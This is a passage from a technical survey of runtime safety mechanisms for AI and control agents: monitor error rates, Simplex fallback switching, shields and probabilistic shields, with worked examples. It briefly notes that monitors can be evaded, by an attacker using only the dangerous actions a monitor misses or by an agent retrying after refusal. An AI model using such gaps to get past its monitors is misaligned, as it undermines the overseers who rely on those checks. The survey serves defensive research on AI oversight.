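If false alarms are independent, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per action would halt 63% of harmless runs of 1,000 actions. To halt only 5% of them, it would need a rate of about one false alarm in 19,500 actions.

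In practice, errors tend to cluster. A monitor that always raises a false alarm on the same unusual command will halt only the runs that use it, so it halts fewer runs than the formula predicts. If we don't assume that errors are independent, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per action could halt anywhere from 0.1% to 100% of runs.

A false alarm usually only causes a delay, but where halting is unsafe, it can cause the violation the safeguard is meant to prevent. If the migration agent makes 200 calls while the lock is on, a monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate per call will halt 18% of faultless migrations during that period. Unless someone steps in, each halted migration will break the ten-minute rule.

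The same formula applies to misses. If a monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, it has a 65% chance of missing at least one of ten dangerous actions. That chance is higher if the agent can retry after a refusal.

Dangerous actions are also rare, so even a monitor that seldom flags safe actions can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions and flags 0.1% of safe ones. In a million actions, it will catch 90 dangerous ones, miss 10 and raise about 1,000 false alarms. More than nine in ten alarms will then be false, and the people who review them may well start approving flagged actions without checking them.

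A measured detection rate is an average over the actions in a test. It can be used to predict the average for new actions from the same source, with a margin of error that depends on the size of the test. For example, Anthropic's 17% miss rate on 52 dangerous actions has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic's later test on 1,053 commands is precise to within about two percentage points, but only for commands like the ones tested.

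Neither figure applies to a particular action, or to an agent that chooses its actions to get past the monitor. If an attacker can work out which 10% of dangerous actions a monitor misses, and uses only those, the monitor will detect none of them. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore class learned monitors' resistance to attack as empirical, with no formal guarantee about what an accepted call may do.

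### Whether an agent needs three layers of checks

A natural response to fallible checks is to use several. The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* goes further and argues that no single layer can certify an agent as safe. It divides safety into three questions, each of which depends on information that becomes available at a different time:

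- Does the plan match the user's intent and the applicable policies? The paper wants this settled before the agent observes anything.
- Is the environment in a condition in which the agent is certified to act? This has to wait for observations.
- Does the action stay within its limits as it unfolds? Only monitoring during execution can answer this.

In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit three rooms. The first layer rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours. The second blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third stops the robot when a resident steps into its path. According to the paper, designers who merge two of these layers either make a decision without the information it needs or rebuild the separate stages inside one component.

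The argument is convincing against safeguards that check only the user's request or the agent's initial plan, because a check at noon cannot establish that a copy made at 12:03 will match the original. The argument is much weaker against a monitor that runs throughout and makes each check when the information for it arrives. The paper counts such a monitor as three layers with hidden boundaries, which makes its thesis hard to refute but much less striking. The paper concedes in an appendix that single-layer certification is logically possible.

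Schneider's work shows, however, that several security automata for safety properties can always be combined into one that rejects whatever any of them would reject, so a single monitor with all the information can enforce every safety property that three can. Schneider still recommends keeping the rules separate, because people can understand them more easily and different components can enforce them. Similarly, the best case for three layers is that outsiders can audit each one separately.

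The paper's requirement that the policy check come before any observation is also doubtful. It is based on the fact that many actions are irreversible, but that only justifies a check before each action. A language-model agent chooses its calls based on earlier results, and whether a deletion complies with the company's policy can depend on the result of the comparison.

The layers are linked by probabilistic contracts. Each layer guarantees a property with some probability, provided that its assumption holds, and this property is the next layer's assumption. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities *p*<sub>U</sub>, *p*<sub>O</sub> and *p*<sub>F</sub>, the probability that all three hold is at least

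*p*<sub>U</sub> + *p*<sub>O</sub> + *p*<sub>F</sub> − 2.

When three layers guard against different dangers, safety requires all of them to work. If each has a 99% chance of working, the chance that all three work is at least 97%. If three backup monitors instead look for the same danger and each misses 10% of dangerous actions, only 0.1% get past all three when their errors are independent, but up to 10% do when they share the same blind spots.

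One of the paper's other formulas is wrong. It adds to the bound above the probability of each pair of layers failing together, and the paper presents the result as a better lower bound. The result overstates safety by the probability that all three layers fail at once. If they fail together in 10% of runs and never fail otherwise, the formula gives a safety of 100%, but the true figure is 90%. Adding the probabilities for only two of the three pairs gives a valid bound. As the paper points out, joint failures are a realistic concern when several layers use the same language model.

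The probabilities are also hard to estimate. Each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it, so the usual statistics for independent samples do not apply. The probabilities must also be measured again whenever the model changes. The paper therefore calls its formulas "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates".

Its empirical evidence is indirect. None of sixteen agents scored above 60% on a 2024 safety benchmark, and they scored lower on the safety of their actions (30.4%) than on the safety of their text (68.4%). These scores do not show that three layers would fix the problem.

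Each layer in the proposal also has a fallback policy for situations that its checks cannot resolve. The care robot can hold still when someone steps in front of it, because a stationary robot in a corridor is usually harmless. Halting the migration leaves the lock on, no matter how many layers of checks the halt has passed, so one of the fallbacks would have to release it.

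## How simplex switches control to a verified controller

A fallback controller that can release the lock is useful only if it takes over in time to do so. The Simplex architecture provides a rule for when to switch to the fallback, and a proof that this rule keeps the system safe whatever the agent does.

### Sorting with a program nobody trusts

Lui Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, introduces the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved that bubble sort, a simple and slow method, is correct. They also have a much faster program that is too complicated to verify. They can use the fast program safely if they add a few small parts around it:

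- A verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any.
- When the program finishes, the same component goes through the list once to check that it is in order. This takes time proportional to the length of the list, which is far less than sorting takes.
- A timer runs out if the program takes longer than promised.

If the list fails the check or the timer runs out, the system uses bubble sort instead. The output is therefore always correct, and Sha points out that this would hold even if the untrusted sorter were a person. The total time is also limited, because the worst case is a failed attempt followed by a bubble sort.

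Copying the records in the migration is a task of this kind. The agent can copy them by any method, because a simple program can compare the two databases afterwards and make a slow, reliable copy if they differ. A bad copy does no harm while the old database still exists.

Most control commands can't be handled this way. Whether a command to move a rudder by three degrees is correct depends on where the aircraft is going and what the pilot does next, so nobody can judge it from the command alone. A command also takes effect as soon as it is issued, so a bad one can't be discarded afterward. Sha's solution is to test the state that a command would lead to. The safeguard rejects any command that might take the system into a state where it cannot be kept stable, and lets every other command through, even a poor one.

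Sha's example is a pump that lets a patient take more morphine after surgery by pressing a button. The patient is an unverifiable controller of a potentially lethal device. The pump only has to check whether another dose would be dangerous, not whether the pain justifies it.

### The trusted parts

Zheng and colleagues describe Simplex as separating "capability" from "authority", meaning that the agent may be the most capable part of the system but affects the environment only while the decision module allows it to.

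Sha sets three obligations for the trusted parts:

- **Protection.** Faults in the agent cannot corrupt the fallback or the decision module.
- **Timeliness.** The trusted parts always run on schedule.
- **Fault tolerance.** The fallback works correctly despite every fault that the designers have assumed can happen.

Protection is close to Dobrin and Chmiel's requirement that a control run in a separate process, and Sha's group went further by planning to put the fallback on its own chip, where an operating system crash could not affect it. Timeliness matters more here than for a halting monitor, because a monitor that is slow to approve a harmless action usually just delays it, while a fallback that brakes too late fails to prevent a crash. Fault tolerance covers only the faults that the designers assumed. Simplex handles software faults but not hardware faults, which require spare components.

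### The switching rule and its proof

In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues define a state as *recoverable* if the fallback, taking over in that state, would keep the system safe forever. The definition has no time limit because there is no general bound on how long a fallback needs to overcome a system's momentum. The set of all recoverable states is the fallback's *recoverable region*, written *R* here. *R* depends on the fallback, and a better fallback has a larger one.

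The decision module checks the system once per cycle, every Δ*t* seconds. At each check it reads the current state *x* and the agent's proposed action *u*, which will stay in force until the next check. It then works out every state that the system could reach in that time, allowing for disturbances such as wind. The agent keeps control for one more cycle only if

1. every state the system could reach during the cycle is safe, and
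2. every state it could be in at the end of the cycle is in *R*.

If either condition fails, the fallback takes over immediately.

The rule checks one cycle ahead, not just whether the present state is in *R*. Otherwise, the agent could leave *R* just after a check, and by the next one the fallback might no longer be able to prevent an accident. Checking further ahead is unnecessary because the fallback's guarantee covers everything after that cycle.

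The proof is by induction on the checks. Suppose the system is in *R* at one check. If the module leaves the agent in control, condition 1 keeps the system safe until the next check, and condition 2 ensures that it is in *R* at that check. If the module hands control to the fallback, the system stays safe by the definition of *R*. It also stays in *R*, because the fallback continues to keep it safe from every state it passes through. A system that starts in *R* is therefore safe at all times.

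This argument doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so the agent could be a neural network, a random number generator or an adversary. But it does assume that the module measures the state correctly, that its model covers everything the environment can do in one cycle, and that the no-bypass condition holds.

### A car approaching a wall

For example, a car might be heading for a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s², so the car needs *v*²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The decision module checks the car every half second, and the agent can accelerate the car at up to 2 m/s².

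If the module waited until the car was 40 metres away, it could be too late, because the car might be 41 metres away at one check and far too close at the next. In the worst case the agent accelerates for the whole half second. The car then covers

20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres

and reaches 21 m/s, from which braking takes 21²/10 = 44.1 metres. The agent may therefore keep control only if the wall is at least 54.35 metres away.

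Suppose the car is 60 metres from the wall at one check. That is far enough for the agent to keep control, and it accelerates as hard as it can. At the next check the car is 49.75 metres away at 21 m/s. Another cycle of full acceleration would leave it 39 metres away at 22 m/s, and it would need 48.4 metres to stop. The module therefore switches to the verified controller, which stops the car 5.65 metres short of the wall.

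The threshold of 54.35 metres is based on the worst action the agent could take next. If the module has access to the proposed action, as Yang and colleagues assume, it can let the agent get closer. For an agent travelling at 20 m/s that proposes to slow at 1 m/s², the threshold falls to 47.9 metres. Checking less often raises the worst-case threshold, which reaches 101.6 metres with a check every two seconds.

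The fallback matters much more than either of these. If it can only cut the power and let the car coast, slowing at 0.5 m/s², the car needs 400 metres to stop and the handover has to come about 451 metres from the wall. A halting monitor would also just cut the power, so it would have to stop the agent that far away to guarantee that the car never hits the wall.

### Finding the recoverable region

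A formula gives the region exactly for the car, but for most systems engineers have to use a smaller region that they can prove is recoverable.

One method uses a *barrier certificate*, a function *B* of the state that is positive in every unsafe state and never increases while the fallback is in control. If *B* is zero or less at the handover, it can never become positive, so the system never becomes unsafe. For the car, let *B* = *v*²/10 − *d*, where *v* is its speed and *d* is its distance to the wall. During braking, both terms fall by *v* metres per second, so *B* stays constant. At 20 m/s and 40 metres from the wall, *B* is zero. It is still zero after a second of braking, when the car is doing 15 m/s with 22.5 metres left.

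An older method uses a *Lyapunov function*, whose value decreases under the fallback controller until the system comes to rest, like the energy of a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Because the value only decreases, the system can't leave a region where the function is below a fixed value. This is quick to compute for linear systems, but it also proves that the system will come to rest, which safety doesn't require.

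Engineers can also use *reachability analysis*, which calculates a set containing every state the system could reach. It works for many kinds of system, but the computation required tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables. The set also includes some states the system can't reach, and this error builds up over time, so an analysis with no time limit may never reach a conclusion. Yang and colleagues therefore compute a barrier certificate beforehand to find *R*, where the guarantee has to last forever, and use reachability analysis during operation, where it only has to cover one cycle.

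One test used a water tank whose level must stay between 0 and 11. A program took about a second to find a recoverable range of 0.04 to 10.97, over 99% of the safe range. Because the program that searches for certificates can make numerical errors, a separate solver checked the result, which took another 0.2 seconds. However, turning off the pump adds one more unit of water, so a level of 10.5 is recoverable only if the pump is already off. The decision module therefore has to read the pump's state as well as the water level.

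Their other test was a car that has to stop at a sign. The method found a certificate only when they moved the sign 1.3 units closer than its real position of 11.3, so the fallback would take over earlier than necessary. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports less premature switching on a larger problem, a simulated microgrid with several energy sources and a neural network as the agent. The fallback took over only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable, and the system stayed safe even when attackers tampered with the neural network's inputs.

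### NASA's machine-checked framework

The induction above is short, but real systems add complications such as delayed measurements, and a slip in the proof could be fatal. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, therefore wrote out the architecture in PVS, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The researchers, all at NASA's Langley Research Center, proved a general rule that reduces the safety of the whole system to three statements about its parts. In these, *M* is the condition under which the agent may stay in control, and *G* is a condition that has to hold when the fallback takes over:

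1. The system starts in a safe state, and *M* or *G* is true.
2. If the agent runs from any safe state and loses control at most τ seconds after *M* fails, the system stays safe, and *G* is true whenever *M* is not.
3. If the fallback starts when *G* is true, the system stays safe for as long as the fallback runs.

Engineers who prove these statements for their own system do not need a new proof that the combination is safe. The agent can remain a black box. In the paper's example, a vehicle must stop before a wall, and the proof uses only the agent's maximum acceleration. *G* requires that the vehicle has covered at most half of the available distance and is going slowly enough to stop in the other half.

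The delay τ is needed because a real monitor takes samples and may be late to detect that *M* has failed. Slagel and colleagues found the longest delay their example could tolerate while trying to prove it safe. The proof covers a model of the system, not the code in a vehicle or the accuracy of its sensors, and the researchers do not address the difficulties of industrial deployment.

### Two aircraft

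According to Sha, the Boeing 777 is an example of this principle in use. It has a complex main controller, written for the 777 and optimised for a wide range of conditions, and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older Boeing 747. While the main controller is flying, it should keep the aircraft within limits the secondary one can handle. A separate scheme of redundant computers deals with hardware faults.

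The secondary controller is trusted because of more than 25 years of service, not because it was proved correct. That record is substantial evidence, though Boeing gathered it on a different aircraft. Fallbacks for language-model agents may also have to be judged on their service records, and few have a comparable one.

In the F-16's ground-collision system, which rescued the unconscious student pilot in 2016, the pilot is in the role of the agent. The system keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now, without a map of the recoverable region. It starts the recovery when that path, plus a safety buffer, meets the terrain. It always rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance and that pilots trust one they recognise. The system returns control to the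 pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

Its designers worked hard to keep it from intervening too early. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery that began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not count as a nuisance. During development, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

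The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. The system does not act during landing or refuelling. It also does not act when a component it depends on has failed, because a faulty sensor could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

This last choice is the opposite of the fail-closed design that Dobrin and Chmiel recommend for AI agents. It makes sense for the F-16, since a trained pilot is normally in control and stopping every action is not an option in the air. The case for it is much weaker when the agent is the untrusted component. Because of the exceptions, the system also lacks the full Simplex guarantee, which requires the decision module to be on at all times.

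An aircraft may need several fallbacks, and these can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design with one fallback for avoiding terrain and another for staying within permitted airspace. If both dangers are imminent, the design handles the more critical one first, so the aircraft might pull up to avoid the ground and cross the airspace boundary. The combination can fail even if each fallback is correct on its own. To guarantee both rules, engineers need a single fallback that satisfies both at once, and its recoverable region may be smaller than the overlap of the two separate fallbacks' regions.

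### Checking a plan instead of the fallback

Proving that a fallback is safe from a whole region of states can be harder than designing it. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid the problem by checking one plan at a time. Neither the agent nor the fallback has to be verified. Each cycle works as follows:

1. The agent proposes its next command.
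2. The fallback builds a plan that begins with this command and ends in something the system can do safely forever, such as standing still or flying in circles.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the environment is uncertain, it calculates all the states that the plan could lead to.
4. If the plan is safe throughout, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

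The module therefore always has a plan that it has already found to be safe. If it has one at the start and never accepts an unsafe one, the system stays safe even if both controllers produce nonsense. A module that rejected every plan would also keep the system safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, which shows that the module never overrides the agent if each of the agent's commands leaves some safe plan available, the fallback finds such a plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

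The researchers tested the design on simulated F-16s that start around a circle and fly straight at one another. The aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. The fallback was a set of neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for drones. The researchers adapted this fallback from pairs of aircraft to larger groups, where it sometimes fails.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, neural networks alone | Closest approach, black-box simplex |
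|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but pushed the aircraft much further off course than necessary. With fifteen, the aircraft formed something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

The guarantee now depends on the accuracy of the simulation. A margin of six inches between fighter jets is meaningful only if the predictions are exact, and here the module followed a single predicted path with no allowance for wind or sensor error. The simulation also has to finish within each two-second cycle. It ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so one processor handling all fifteen in turn could look only about seven seconds ahead. If a check runs out of time, the module falls back on its stored plan, which is still safe, but the agent loses control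 more often.

Mehmood and colleagues did allow for uncertainty in another experiment with seven ground robots. Calculating all the positions the robots might reach took about two milliseconds. In a harder test without uncertainty, twelve robots had to cross a circle while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The module rejected ten proposed plans, and all the robots reached their targets without coming closer than 1.724 units to each other.

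Simplex for software agents could benefit from this variant, because a language model could write the backup plan as well as the next action. Using it would require a simulator of databases and online services as trustworthy as a model of flight.

### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, an agent that lost control to the verified controller stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. This is sensible if a software bug caused the switch, but it wastes a good agent that made one mistake. But if the decision module returns control too readily, the system may switch back and forth between controllers, which can wear out machinery.

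Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use a stricter condition for returning control to the agent than for taking it away. One of their test systems is a small rover that navigates around obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s. At full speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. That distance covers 0.2 metres for braking, 0.2 metres of required clearance and a centimetre for gaps between the rover's sensors. The agent gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which guarantees it several steps before the fallback could be needed again. Another method is to simulate the agent for a while and return control if it would not trigger the switch. The choice of return condition affects performance but not safety, because the ordinary switching rule applies again as soon as the agent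 is in control.

While the fallback is in control, the agent keeps proposing actions, which the system does not carry out. The system retrains the agent with a penalty for every proposal that would have left the recoverable region. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 rover runs. Phan and colleagues then tested the agent without the fallback from 1,000 starting points, before and after this retraining. The agent would have triggered the switch in 100 runs before retraining and 8 after, and it reached its target in 865 runs before and 970 after.

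They also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. No controller can take insulin back out of the body, so the safest thing the fallback can do is turn off the pump. Doing nothing is a real fallback here, but it has to begin before the patient has received too much insulin. The researchers deliberately started with a poorly trained agent, which triggered the switch in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

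A separate experiment on balancing a pendulum showed that penalties were essential. The researchers trained some agents by replacing each dangerous action with a safe one and teaching the agent only from the replacement. When they later tested these agents without the safeguard, all 1,000 runs ended in a dangerous action. Agents that had been penalized for such actions proposed none. An agent that has only worked with a safeguard may therefore depend on it completely.

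The safety proof holds for any agent, so retraining does not weaken it. But retraining teaches the agent to avoid triggering the switch, which is the same as avoiding danger only if the switching condition is correct. If the model behind the condition misses a danger, retraining does not teach the agent to avoid it.

### Enlarging the region during operation

When the proven region is smaller than the true one, the fallback takes over earlier than it needs to. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that enlarges the proven region while it runs. Each time the agent is about to leave the proven region, the fallback takes over as usual. The system then tries to prove that the fallback would have been safe from the state the agent was heading for. If it succeeds, it adds that state, and all those the fallback would pass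 through from there, to the region. The next time the agent heads for that state, the module lets it continue.

If the proof fails, the system looks for a *patch*, a short series of commands that would return it from the new state to the known region. The patch becomes part of the fallback and enlarges the region. The system attempts proofs only for states the agent tries to enter, so engineers do not have to analyse states that never arise. A replacement agent that behaves differently would trigger more interventions at first, but it would be no less safe.

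Maderbacher and colleagues also extend Simplex to rules with deadlines, such as "whenever this happens, that must follow within *t* seconds". The company's rule about the lock has this form. They add a clock to the state, so that a lock set two minutes ago and a lock set nine minutes ago count as different states, and the first may be recoverable when the second is not.

A fallback controller may have to return the system to normal operation by a deadline. According to *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026), existing methods usually guarantee only that the system will eventually be safe, and only from a small region of states. The paper's method designs the fallback to recover from as large a region as possible while still meeting the deadline. The deadline can shrink this region because the fallback may recover too slowly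 from some states.

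## How shields and safety filters restrict what an agent may do

Simplex keeps the agent within the states from which one particular fallback controller can keep the system safe. If that fallback brakes gently, Simplex takes control of the car from the agent even when harder braking would still prevent a crash. Engineers compute a shield from the safety property and a model of the environment. It allows every action after which at least one policy could still keep the system safe, so it doesn't depend on one fallback. The states in which such a policy exists form the *maximal safe set*, written *W* here.

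### Solving a game against the environment

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes shields for agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. In one example, an agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. It has to learn to use as little energy as possible, although nobody knows how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. Engineers do know that 1 to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and that 0 to 1 litre flows out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

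The shield for the tank takes five steps:

1. Engineers write the requirement as a safety automaton, a state machine much like Schneider's security automata. It tracks how long the valve has held its setting, and it enters an error state if the valve switches too soon or the level leaves the range from 1 to 99 litres.
2. They write a second automaton, the *abstraction*, which describes how the level can change. It leaves out the heater. It may allow changes that never happen in the real tank, but it must not rule out any that can.
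3. A program combines the two automata into a game. On each turn the environment picks the next observation and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the game reaches the error state. It wins if the environment does something the abstraction rules out, because the shield only has to work where the abstraction is correct.
4. The program deletes every state in which the environment has a move that leaves the agent no way to reach a remaining state. Each deletion can doom other states, so the program repeats this until a pass deletes nothing. The states that remain are *W*.
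5. In each remaining state, the shield allows exactly those actions that lead to another remaining state.

If *W*₀ is the set of states that do not yet break the rules, step 4 computes

*W*ᵢ₊₁ = {*g* in *W*ᵢ : for every observation *l* there is an action *a* with δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) in *W*ᵢ},

where δ gives the next state. There are finitely many states, so the sequence must stop shrinking.

The game for the tank has 602 states, and we can follow the deletions by hand. If the tank holds 1 litre and the valve has to stay closed for at least one more second, the tank could run dry in that second, so the first pass deletes this state. The second pass deletes the state with 2 litres and two seconds to go, because it could lead to the one just deleted. Closing the valve at 3 litres could lead to that state, so the shield forbids it. The shield allows closing at 4 litres, because at least 1 litre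 will remain when the valve can open again. Opening the valve can add up to 6 litres in three seconds, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. The deletions produce these limits of 4 and 93 litres, which the engineers did not write into the rules.

The same method would work for the lock in the migration if the state recorded how long the lock had been held. Suppose releasing the lock takes up to one minute and a copying job takes up to six. The shield would let the agent start copying if the lock had been held for three minutes, since 3 + 6 + 1 = 10, but not if it had been held for four.

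### Offering a list or correcting a choice

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield before or after the agent's decision. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent propose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

A preemptive shield leaves every choice to the agent, but the agent must be built to accept a changing list of allowed actions. A post-posed shield works with a finished agent that wasn't designed for a shield, so it is easier to add to a product someone else has built. However, when the agent chooses an unsafe action, the basic construction replaces it with an arbitrary safe one, which may be useless for the task. The agent can reduce this problem by submitting a ranking of actions. The shield then takes the first safe action in the ranking and picks its own only if they are all unsafe.

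Neither arrangement reliably produces an agent that is safe without its shield. With a post-posed shield, the agent can learn that a dangerous proposal earns a good reward, because the reward comes from the safe action that replaced it. Penalizing blocked proposals worked for the pendulum agents that Phan and colleagues trained. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) reports that penalties worked less well for agents trained on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. The shield improved performance during training, but in most experiments, with or without penalties, the resulting agents behaved less safely without it than agents that had never had one.

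### Minimum interference

A shield could be safe by blocking nearly everything, so Alshiekh and colleagues also require *minimum interference*. The shield may block an action only if the environment could then force a violation whatever the agent did next. They prove this by constructing, for any blocked action, an environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far. In that environment, the action creates a nonzero probability of a violation, which no later choice can reduce to zero. Any other shield built from the same abstraction would therefore have to block the action too.

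How much the shield restricts the agent depends heavily on the abstraction. If engineers knew only that up to 10 litres a second could flow into the tank, the shield would forbid opening the valve when the tank held more than 69 litres, and this would still count as minimum interference.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game *Seaquest* and the water tank. The car had to learn to drive around a block. Without a shield it was still crashing at the end of training, but with one it never crashed and learned faster. In *Seaquest*, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, with no effect on the score. Agents controlling the tank found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In the larger grid world, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones found the shortest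 route.

Each shield whose computation time the paper reports took about two seconds or less to compute. But these are small problems, and in the grid worlds the abstraction was an exact copy of the environment. The tests show that a shield need not slow learning down when a good model is available, but they don't measure how hard it is to get such a model.

### When the agent keeps making mistakes

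An agent that observes the real state after each correction can continue from there. Some controllers instead keep their own record of the system's state, and a correction makes that record wrong.

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for computer hardware too complex to verify. In its example, a controller operates the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green lights at the same time, and both must be red before green passes from one to the other. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller turns the highway green as well. The shield can't halt the lights or wait for more information, so it must correct the output immediately. It could keep only the farm road green or turn both lights red, but it can't tell which the controller should have produced. It therefore tracks both possibilities and counts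 a second error only if the next output fits neither.

A *k-stabilizing* shield may depart from the controller's output for at most *k* steps in a row after an error. If the controller makes another error during this period, the shield permanently enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer keeps its output close to the controller's. The program starts with *k* = 1 and raises *k* until a shield exists. For the traffic lights, *k* = 1 was enough, and the computation took a fraction of a second. In general, the time grows exponentially with the number of states in the safety automaton.

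For some systems no *k* is large enough. Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2016) found this in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* with a surveillance drone that flies between numbered waypoints and must leave a restricted zone within two steps. Suppose the planner orders the drone to stay at waypoint 12, inside the zone, and the shield sends it to 15 instead. The planner continues as if the drone were at 12 and orders it to 13. No direct route leads from 15 to 13, so the shield sends the drone to 14. If the operator now wants it back at 12, the shield has to redirect it again, so one mistake can keep the drone a step behind the planner forever.

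Their *admissible* shield guarantees the fastest possible recovery whenever it can guarantee recovery. When it can't, it picks the correction that allows the fastest recovery if the planner's commands happen to help. For example, if the drone is at 14 and the planner commands it to stay at 13, the drone can catch up. The shield can also still recover if new errors occur during a recovery, so it needs no permanent fail-safe mode.

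The planner's cooperation affects only how soon the shield stops correcting it. A hostile planner could prolong the corrections indefinitely, but it could not make the drone break the rules. Computing the shield took longer than for the traffic lights. With 15 waypoints, it took 12 seconds for the rule about direct routes alone and 690 seconds with an added rule that the drone must return within ten steps when its battery is low.

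A language-model agent can be confused in the same way, because it relies on the record of its own calls. If a shield replaces a call, the record should contain the call that actually ran.

### When some risk is unavoidable

The shields described so far guard against every possible outcome, regardless of its probability, so they block an action that has even a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a violation. If every action carries some risk, *W* is empty and no such shield exists.

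A *probabilistic shield* uses a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for each action. For each action, a program calculates the probability of a violation if the agent makes the safest possible choices afterwards. The shield blocks the action if this probability is above a fixed threshold, or if it is too far above the probability for the safest available action. The second rule always leaves at least one action available. To save time, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues calculate the risk only for the next *k* steps, so the agent can still reach a state where every action is dangerous.

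Even with an unlimited horizon, a threshold on each step may not limit the risk of the whole run, because each check covers only the risk still to come. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three steps. At each of the first two, the agent can choose a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. The third step carries a 10% risk whatever the agent does. Suppose the acceptable risk for the run is 20%. The risky action passes the check at the first step, because an agent that then chooses the safe action at the second has a total risk of 1 − 0.9² = 19%. The risky action also passes at the second step, where the risk from the two remaining steps is again 19%. But an agent that takes both risky actions has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

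Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield of the usual kind can be both safe and minimally interfering when the acceptable risk lies strictly between 0 and 1. In their proof, a coin toss sends the agent to room A or room B, each room has a button that causes a disaster, and the acceptable risk is 50%. An agent that would press the button only in room A is acceptable, as is one that would press it only in room B, but an agent that would press both is not. The shield sees only one room in any run, so it must permit both buttons to allow both acceptable agents. It then also permits the third agent, which always causes a disaster.

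A shield therefore has to make some assumption about what the agent would have done in the other room:

- An *optimistic* shield is built on the assumption that the agent would have acted as safely as possible. It allows every acceptable policy, but the total risk can exceed the limit.
- A *pessimistic* shield is built on the opposite assumption. It always respects the limit, but in the experiments it allowed no more than a shield that tolerates no risk.
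- A *saturated* shield settles the matter in advance, for instance by permitting the button only in room A. It respects the limit, and it could not allow any further policy without breaking it.

Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, and they approach one step by step. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through choices the agent has made and permit each one if the worst permitted policy would still respect the limit. The order matters, because permitting one choice early can leave too little of the allowed risk for a more useful one. The shield can also be expanded between the agent's runs, but not during a run, because that could allow unsafe policies.

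In a simulated drone delivery with a 20% limit on crash risk, an agent that ignored safety had a 24% risk of crashing. A zero-risk shield allowed 20.7% of the agent's choices. A shield built from recorded choices allowed 65.6% and brought the risk to exactly 20%. A per-step threshold allowed every choice, so the risk stayed at 24%. In a power-management task, the same kind of threshold left the risk at 47.9% when the limit was 1%. On the larger of two delivery maps, the per-step threshold allowed 91.5% of choices, compared with 74.3% for a shield that guaranteed the limit, and it kept the risk within 20%, though nothing in its design ensured that it would.

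### Carrying a budget, and estimating the probabilities

These results assume that the probabilities are known. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that each probability lies in a known range, and its shield must keep the risk below the limit for the worst values in those ranges.

The shield carries a *violation budget*, the probability of a violation that is still acceptable from the present state on. With each action, the agent also states how it wants to divide the budget among the possible next states. If the present budget is *y* and state *s*′ would receive *b*(*s*′), the shield allows the choice when

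Σ *P*(*s*′) *b*(*s*′) ≤ *y*

for every set of probabilities *P* within the ranges. Each *b*(*s*′) must be at least β(*s*′), an upper bound on the lowest risk that some policy could achieve from *s*′. A state that already breaks the rules has β = 1.

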